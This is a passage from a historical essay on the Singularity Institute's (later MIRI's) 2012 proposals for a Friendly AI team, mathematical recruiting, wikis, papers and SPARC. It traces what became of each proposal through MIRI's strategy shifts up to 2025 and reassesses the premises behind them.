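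Muehlhauser answered that he had written about the medal-winning *level* and that the IMO was not its only measure. Another commenter, apparently also from SI, asked for any better predictor of raw ability than the IMO, the Putnam competition for undergraduates or a perfect score on the mathematics SAT at an early age. Someone suggested original research, but few school students get the chance to do any, and their advisers often choose the problem and guide them through it.

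The best defence of using contests to identify talent came from a commenter who was evidently Paul Christiano, an SI research associate and IMO silver medallist. He agreed that contests miss most people of similar ability, but thought they produce far fewer false positives than almost any other sign available before a research career begins.

Later evidence fits this view. *Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2024) matched the winners of 126 major science prizes from 2010 to 2023 with olympiad records. About one in 56 IMO gold medallists had won such a prize, compared with one in 862 alumni of Caltech, the most successful of the ten universities in the comparison. Of the top 100 scorers at the 2000 IMO, 65% had earned doctorates. Yet IMO participants had won only 12.6% of the mathematics prizes, though fewer students competed when the older winners were at school.

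These figures counter the objection that medals are a poor predictor of future research. But they concern only the first of Muehlhauser's six traits, and success in established sciences may not predict success on problems that nobody has yet defined.

Readers also questioned whether the team needed such exceptional mathematicians. One reader of *Reaching young math/compsci talent* asked why typical graduate students would not be good enough, and which problems were unusually hard. Muehlhauser replied that he would have liked to share "Open Problems in Friendly AI" but could not, so outsiders had no way to check the requirement. A young mathematician suggested hiring more average mathematicians who met the other criteria, arguing that a new theory needs a few people with original ideas and many more to develop them.

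### Inventors and mathematicians

Another reader thought that SI was looking for people in the wrong profession. The reader argued that a Friendly AI would be a practical invention, and that inventors such as Edison and the Wright brothers were seldom mathematicians. The Wrights' most powerful tool was a wind tunnel. The reader thought SI should look for the people who would otherwise build AGI first, and that they would probably have no record of prestigious work.

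When someone offered Alan Turing and John von Neumann as counterexamples, the reader answered that engineers had built the first computers. Tommy Flowers designed Colossus, the British codebreaking machine, and Konrad Zuse built the Z3 in Germany. Inventors could read the mathematics they needed once mathematicians had published it. The reply was that SI was in a hurry and the mathematics it needed did not exist yet, so the team would have to develop it along the way.

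That reply works only if Friendly AI depends on missing mathematics, which was the point in dispute. A better answer is that the Wrights could test a wing, see it fail and try another. SI feared that if a powerful AI failed, there might be no second attempt, so it wanted to be sure of a design before anyone ran it. But Karnofsky had warned about untested plans, and the inability to test a design safely was both why SI needed mathematicians and why their success was in doubt. Doubts about their suitability persisted. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a participant named Jacob was unsure that mathematicians had the best skills for the work.

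### Moral uncertainty and the lone philosopher

Wei Dai argued that some of the six traits conflict. A highly rational person would be very uncertain about morality and so might not be especially altruistic. They might think AI risk was probably the best thing to work on, but would be ready to drop it if new evidence appeared. Wei Dai would choose the more rational candidate over the more altruistic one, and would also look for people who suspect that every idea has hidden flaws.

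Another reader doubted that moral uncertainty would make much difference in practice. People can often help others a great deal with little sacrifice, so even someone who thought selfishness had a fair chance of being right might act more altruistically than most people do. Wei Dai was not convinced, and the two did not settle the matter.

Wei Dai also noticed that the plan seemed to include only one person like Yudkowsky, who worked mainly on philosophy, among a group of mathematicians, and asked who would catch that person's mistakes. If SI could not recruit a second philosopher who was skilled enough, Wei Dai thought, that alone was enough reason not to build the team. One commenter had the impression that SI's staff almost equated mathematical talent with philosophical talent. The response was that studying mathematics can improve a philosopher, but someone with little philosophical talent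 who studies it will just become a mathematician.

Muehlhauser thanked Wei Dai and said he was writing a follow-up that would incorporate these points, but the series ended without one. Wei Dai extended the argument in *Outside View(s) and MIRI’s FAI Endgame* (2013). Based on past attempts to solve philosophical problems, he argued that a team was very unlikely to have complete and correct solutions to all the philosophical problems it would face.

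### Was the preparation useful either way?

Muehlhauser's claim is most plausible for the organisational steps, since good accounts and a steady income would help SI with almost any plan. But they would also help with a harmful one, so a donor who thought SI was making the danger worse, as Karnofsky feared it might be, had no reason to pay for them.

Recruiting and training researchers is riskier. In *How can we ensure that a Friendly AI team will be sane enough?* (2012), Wei Dai considered the similar argument that SI should investigate whether Friendly AI was feasible before deciding whether to build it. The investigation could itself be dangerous, because the researchers might overestimate their abilities, become attached to their status as Friendly AI researchers, or refuse to abandon years of work. If most of them decided to give up, a few might leave and use what they had learned to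 start their own AGI project.

Readers suggested a separate team to judge feasibility, rival teams that attack each other's designs, and staff whose only job is to find mistakes, like the software testers on one NASA project. Wei Dai replied that these safeguards would at least double the resources required and slow the careful team, while developers who ignored the danger continued at full speed.

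Muehlhauser defended his position in a 2013 exchange under the same post. He was less confident than Yudkowsky that MIRI should eventually try to build a Friendly AI. But he thought it very useful to gather talented young people and interest them in Friendly AI theory, strategy and effective altruism, the movement to do as much good as possible with one's time and money. He still expected technical work to yield strategic insights. When Wei Dai asked what MIRI had learned about strategy so far, he answered, "Very little".

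Wei Dai had no objection to recruiting people for strategy or effective altruism, but worried that people who came for the theory might grow interested in the problems for their own sake and keep working on them even if the results mainly helped others build AGI. They would publish papers and attract more researchers with no interest in safety. Wei Dai asked how MIRI would get everyone to stop if it later decided that the work was too dangerous. Muehlhauser did not answer in writing, but said that Yudkowsky had suggested the three of them discuss it in person when Wei Dai came to town a few days later.

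The recruitment plan made this problem worse, because SI would train more people than it kept, and some would leave after a three-month trial. Anyone who had seen the secret work would take dangerous knowledge with them, but SI could hardly test recruits on that work without showing it to them.

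## What became of the proposals after 2012?

SI, which renamed itself MIRI in January 2013, carried out several of the proposals, though often in a different form. Some were already under way when Muehlhauser wrote the posts, so their completion is weak evidence that the series had any influence.

| Proposal | Outcome | Connection with the posts |
|---|---|---|
| Wiki articles on AI risk | Delivered in another form, on LessWrong's wiki | The organisers credited the proposal |
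| Full scholarly wiki | No record found | None |
| Briggs's paper | No record found | SI had already made the grant |
| Five short primers | Delivered in another form, in part | The post announced one of the publications |
| "Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk" | Delivered | Already under way |
| Conference series on AGI impacts | One conference; no record found of a series | Organisers had already planned the first sessions |
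| "Open Problems in Friendly AI" | Delivered in another form, as a research agenda | Similar purpose, no stated link |
| Strategic research | Delivered, then lower priority | Continued earlier work |
| Talks with AGI researchers | Delivered in another form | Similar purpose, no stated link |
| More profitable Singularity Summit | Dropped | SI sold the event instead |
| SPARC | Delivered | Already under way |
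| Friendly AI team | Delivered in another form, as a research group | Similar purpose, no stated link |

### The wiki

In November 2012, SI announced that it had created or greatly expanded a set of articles about AI risk on LessWrong's wiki. It traced the work to Muehlhauser's proposal in May and to Wei Dai's reply that SI could improve the existing wiki instead. This is the best evidence that any of the posts led to something, although SI carried out Wei Dai's cheaper version.

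The announcement thanked eleven people, including Stuart Armstrong of FHI. The project's manager had put content ahead of presentation and hoped that LessWrong users would fix the grammar and style of the articles that still needed work. Wei Dai had also wanted SI's staff to write down their unpublished ideas. Muehlhauser had replied that Carl Shulman was putting some of them on a personal blog, which was quicker than waiting for a new wiki but left the ideas scattered.

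SI described the improvements as preparation for the scholarly wiki. In *How can I reduce existential risk from AI?*, published the same month, Muehlhauser still thought the wiki would be better. There is no record that SI built it. MIRI's 2013 decision to do less outreach may partly explain this, but Muehlhauser had listed the wiki as a resource for strategy researchers, and MIRI soon gave strategy lower priority too.

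### Papers and primers

Briggs's paper on timeless decision theory does not seem to have appeared. MIRI's *2013 in review strategic and expository research* (2014) lists four papers written for journals that year, none of them by Briggs, though MIRI might not have counted a commissioned paper on decision theory. The grant was partly meant to attract the attention of academic philosophers. MIRI (2016) acknowledged in a public question-and-answer session that no leading decision theorist had given its work on the subject a significant public endorsement.

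Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy released the survey of responses to AGI risk as a MIRI technical report in 2013, and the journal *Physica Scripta* published it at the end of 2014. Muehlhauser had already described the survey as work in progress in *Building the AI risk research community* (2012), so the post may have helped raise money for it but was not its origin.

The four journal papers on MIRI's list were closer to strategy work. Shulman and Bostrom wrote about selecting embryos for cognitive enhancement, and Armstrong and colleagues wrote about races to develop AI. Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox discussed safety engineering, and Muehlhauser and Bostrom argued for Friendly AI. Journals had published two of the four and were still considering the other two. Enhancement and arms races were among the unresolved subjects in the November guide, but MIRI did not say that the guide had prompted the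 papers.

MIRI published *Facing the Singularity*, Muehlhauser's own model for the primers, as *Facing the Intelligence Explosion* in February 2013, according to Timelines. He had promised an electronic edition in the primers post, when only the last chapter was missing. His paper with Bostrom, "Why We Need Friendly AI", covered one of the five subjects he had suggested. There is no record of a full set of primers, and in November 2012 he was still asking volunteers to help write it.

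### The Oxford conference

On 10 and 11 December 2012, FHI and another Oxford programme held a conference on the risks and impacts of AGI at St Anne's College. It was the second part of AGI-12, the fifth annual conference on AGI. Oxford Martin School's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2012) invited papers on predicting the effects of AGI and controlling it, and promised to publish a selection in a special volume of an academic journal. SI offered a $1,000 prize for the best paper on AGI safety.

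These were the sessions that Muehlhauser had wanted to expand into a conference series, though the organisers did not mention his post. No annual series followed immediately. In the discussion of *2012 Winter Intelligence Conference videos available*, someone from FHI said the institute was too busy with new projects to hold another winter conference in 2013. FHI expected to hold its conferences every two years, and the next AGI conference was to be in Beijing. SI had helped support a meeting of the field but had not created the regular one that Muehlhauser thought would build a community.

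### The change of strategy in 2013

MIRI spent the first three months of 2013 reconsidering its plans and consulted more than 20 outside advisers. In April, MIRI (2013) announced that it would put less effort into public outreach and concentrate its research on the mathematics of Friendly AI. Research was now its only main activity, whereas it had once also run rationality training and the Singularity Summit.

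The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) had become a separate organisation, as Muehlhauser had planned in June 2012. He had also wanted a more profitable Summit, but Singularity University bought the event in December 2012. MIRI still helped to produce it, with limited effort. Timelines also records a new website in February 2013 and credits Muehlhauser with making the organisation more professional and improving its reputation with donors. His organisational steps had those aims, but the results do not show which steps made the difference.

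Muehlhauser gave his reasons for the new research priority in October 2013, when he and Yudkowsky met Karnofsky, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Muehlhauser thought MIRI had to make technical progress because nobody else would. He also expected that only people trying to design safe systems could answer some strategic questions. One was how much additional work would separate an AGI with harmless goals from one whose small errors made it worse than an indifferent machine.

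He also argued that technical problems attracted more capable researchers than strategy did and interested academics more. MIRI could then draw these researchers into strategy, and Muehlhauser was starting a reading group on a draft of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* to do this. He added that FHI, CFAR and the Centre for Effective Altruism were now doing much of the strategy, training and community-building that MIRI had been doing.

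Steinhardt objected that the more technical safety work people do, the later in an AI's development they can add safety. Building safety in from the start, he said, would take less technical work but much more outreach, because it means influencing the people building the AI. This was a difficulty for the plan, because MIRI believed that safety had to be there from the start but was cutting back on outreach.

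Yudkowsky replied that he had never had much hope of making an arbitrary AGI project safe by bringing it a list of results. He expected success only from a project, not necessarily MIRI's, that had been far more concerned about safety from the beginning than any existing one. This explains why he wanted researchers more than publicity, but in his reply he did not say how such a project would come to exist if MIRI did not build it.

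Amodei asked whether a Friendly AI could include a vision system that had learned from data, even if nobody understood in detail how it worked. Yudkowsky was basically happy with that. He worried about components that chose actions or changed the AI's own program, because a mistake there could permanently alter its goals. He was also pessimistic about adding Friendliness to a finished AI whose architecture had not allowed for it. The disagreement matters because companies have since built the most capable AI systems by training large neural networks, rather than from the kind of design Yudkowsky had in mind.

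### From "Open Problems" to a research agenda

Muehlhauser first suggested "Open Problems in Friendly AI" when he joined SI as an intern in April 2011, as he recalled in *Proposal for “Open Problems in Friendly AI”*, so the document was already overdue when he priced it in June 2012. Yudkowsky still had not written most of it in October 2013, when he told Karnofsky that he needed to describe the problems as quickly as possible, perhaps in a first draft on Facebook.

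In the meantime MIRI held four workshops. The first, on logic, probability and reflection, ran from 11 to 18 November 2012, and the others took place in April, July and September 2013. One result of the first workshop concerned formal systems that assign probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about those same probabilities. Christiano developed it into a talk at Harvard and a draft journal article. Within hours of its release, the mathematicians John Baez and Timothy Gowers were discussing it online, and Muehlhauser took such attention as a sign that technical work was the better way to reach academics.

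In MIRI's *2013 in Review*, Muehlhauser estimated that MIRI had produced about as much public research on Friendly AI in 2013 as in all previous years combined. The earlier total was small, so the estimate is better evidence of MIRI's new priority than of a large amount of research.

Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares wrote the technical agenda that MIRI released in December 2014. They asked how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, how to specify beneficial goals, and how to ensure that the agent helps its programmers correct mistakes. They chose six topics on which they thought researchers could already make progress. The agenda answered the question that new supporters had kept asking SI, though MIRI did not describe it as the document that had been proposed in 2012.

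In 2012 Muehlhauser wanted a version of Solomonoff induction for a predictor that is part of the world it predicts. Soares later included a similar problem, how to do induction from inside an environment, among five large open problems. Another was how to connect an AI's goals to the right things in a realistic model of the world. Soares hoped for serious progress on at least one of the five within five years.

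Scott Garrabrant, another MIRI researcher, soon developed logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. Soares counted it as serious progress on two of the five problems and perhaps a third. According to MIRI, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought the finished work important, but reviewers for Open Philanthropy had been unimpressed by some of the preliminary results.

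Karnofsky had advised donors in 2012 to save their money, but in 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker he helped to found, gave MIRI $500,000. This was slightly more than the estimated cost of the entire scholarly wiki. The grant was not much of an endorsement of MIRI's technical programme, since Open Philanthropy had "strong reservations" about MIRI's research.

### The researchers MIRI hired

In a 2013 exchange with Wei Dai, Muehlhauser wrote that MIRI was still years away from recruiting a Friendly AI team, let alone building a Friendly AI. MIRI hired Fallenstein and Soares in 2014 and four more researchers in 2015. Soares succeeded Muehlhauser as executive director that same year. By October 2016 MIRI hoped to reach 13 to 17 researchers.

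This group resembled the proposed team in size and in its interest in new mathematics, but its members published much of their work and were not trying to build a complete AI. The idea of a good recruit had also changed. Jessica Taylor, one of the researchers, described the ideal colleague as someone who can find parts of a difficult philosophical problem to express mathematically. For its next hires, MIRI prioritized people who could write well and quickly. Neither description mentioned Olympiad results, and Taylor's partly addressed Wei Dai's complaint that SI wanted one philosopher among a group of mathematicians.

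MIRI also said in 2016 that it did not usually think in terms of proving an AI friendly. Researchers might prove that a proposal had a flaw or that, under certain assumptions, one component's error rate would fall, but the main difficulty was working out what properties a safe system should have. This gave proof a more modest role than the one Karnofsky had attacked in 2012.

MIRI was then spending roughly six hours on research for each hour of outreach, but outreach was growing because interest in AI risk had risen sharply. Staff now spent more time talking to AI groups and preparing research collaborations, instead of spreading general ideas about safety. Muehlhauser had proposed such conversations in *Raising safety-consciousness among AGI researchers*, but by 2016 MIRI thought that safety researchers at OpenAI, Google and the universities were often better placed to have them.

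### Secrecy and the turn to policy

In November 2018, Soares announced that MIRI would by default stop disclosing the results of its newer research. One reason was that the results might help people build more capable AI, which was also why Muehlhauser had wanted much of the 2012 agenda kept secret. At the end of 2020, MIRI reported that this research had largely failed and would no longer be its focus. Outsiders had little besides that statement to judge the work by.

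MIRI made a larger change in 2024, when it shifted most of its effort to communication and policy. It had concluded that technical alignment research, which tries to give AI systems the goals their designers intend, was very unlikely to succeed in time. One team worked on technical questions of governance, and MIRI was also somewhat active in Washington, within the limits of its charitable status. It kept some alignment research, but much less than before.

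MIRI cut back its outreach in 2013 to make room for mathematics. In 2024 it reversed those priorities, and its new strategy did not include the plan to build a Friendly AI. Yudkowsky and Soares took their case to a general audience in 2025 with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argued that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone and that governments should stop its development.

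### SPARC

SPARC, the summer programme for mathematically gifted school students, lasted much longer than most projects in the series. In *Reaching young math/compsci talent*, Muehlhauser estimated its cost at about $30,000, with the first session already scheduled for 6 August 2012. According to *SPARC 2013 curriculum development workshop*, Christiano and Steinhardt, both former IMO contestants, organised the next session with CFAR. Steinhardt was recruiting young mathematicians in the same year that he questioned whether mathematicians had the best skills for MIRI's work.

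By 2015 the programme cost about $90,000 a year and was more closely related to AI risk. The 2012 plan had no classes on existential risk, but a proposal that the Future of Life Institute funded in 2015 included many classes on AI and related subjects, two of them about AI's effects on society.

Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality* (2016) announced a two-year grant of $304,000 for SPARC, partly to pay for a logistics manager. All the main organisers except Anna Salamon were unpaid. The grant investigator was Nick Beckstead, whom Muehlhauser had named in 2012 as someone drawn to existential risk by one of Bostrom's papers. Open Philanthropy gave another $700,000 in 2022 and $180,000 in 2024, bringing the total to $1,184,000. Its *SPARC* (2024) called the last of these an "exit grant".

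The funder thought highly of several instructors and was confident that SPARC attracted unusually talented students. It also admitted in 2016 that SPARC's effect was hard to assess, because the programme was young and its students were still at school. The grants show that a well-informed donor found the idea promising for eight years, but not how many students went into AI safety or how many would have done so after an ordinary mathematics camp.

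### Muehlhauser's later work

Muehlhauser moved to Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in 2025, and there he chose among other people's proposals instead of asking donors to fund his own. He still faced the shortage of strategic knowledge that he had described in 2012. In 2020 he wrote that it was difficult to know which intermediate goals, if achieved, would clearly improve the chances of a good outcome from advanced AI.

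He nevertheless became more specific about regulation. The November guide had set out who favoured controls on AGI and who opposed them, without taking a side. In April 2023, Muehlhauser published twelve tentative ideas for American policy, a political form of direct work. They included licences for developing the most advanced models and requirements to test them.

### Three premises from 2012

The field is now much larger than the eight or so AI risk researchers, several of them part-time, whom Muehlhauser counted. Stephen McAleese estimated in 2025 that the equivalent of about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, 600 of them on technical research. The two counts used different methods and defined the field differently, but no reasonable adjustment would close a gap of more than a hundredfold. In 2012, a donor could noticeably enlarge the field by funding one researcher. That is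 no longer true of the field as a whole, though it may still be true of particular neglected subjects.

Muehlhauser also knew of no group pushing for AGI regulation or a ban. PauseAI, founded in 2023, campaigns for an international halt to the most advanced AI development, and MIRI now argues for such a halt too. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a public statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. Companies have continued to develop more capable systems, so these campaigns do not refute Muehlhauser's doubt that a ban could succeed.

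The third premise, which Muehlhauser stated in *Building toward a Friendly AI team*, was that such a team would need people with the mathematical ability of olympiad medallists. AI systems scored 100% at the 2026 IMO (AFP, 2026, *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*), and AI has also solved major open problems in mathematics.

Machines could now produce much of the new mathematics that Muehlhauser expected from a small team, so the case for a group of human medallists is far weaker. But before "Open Problems" was written, he had explained that most of its problems were philosophical and that researchers would first have to turn them into mathematics. Computers can check a proof whether a person or a machine produced it, but they cannot check in the same way whether its definitions capture what people mean by a safe AI. A team that left those definitions to an AI would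 be relying on the judgement of the kind of system it was trying to make safe.
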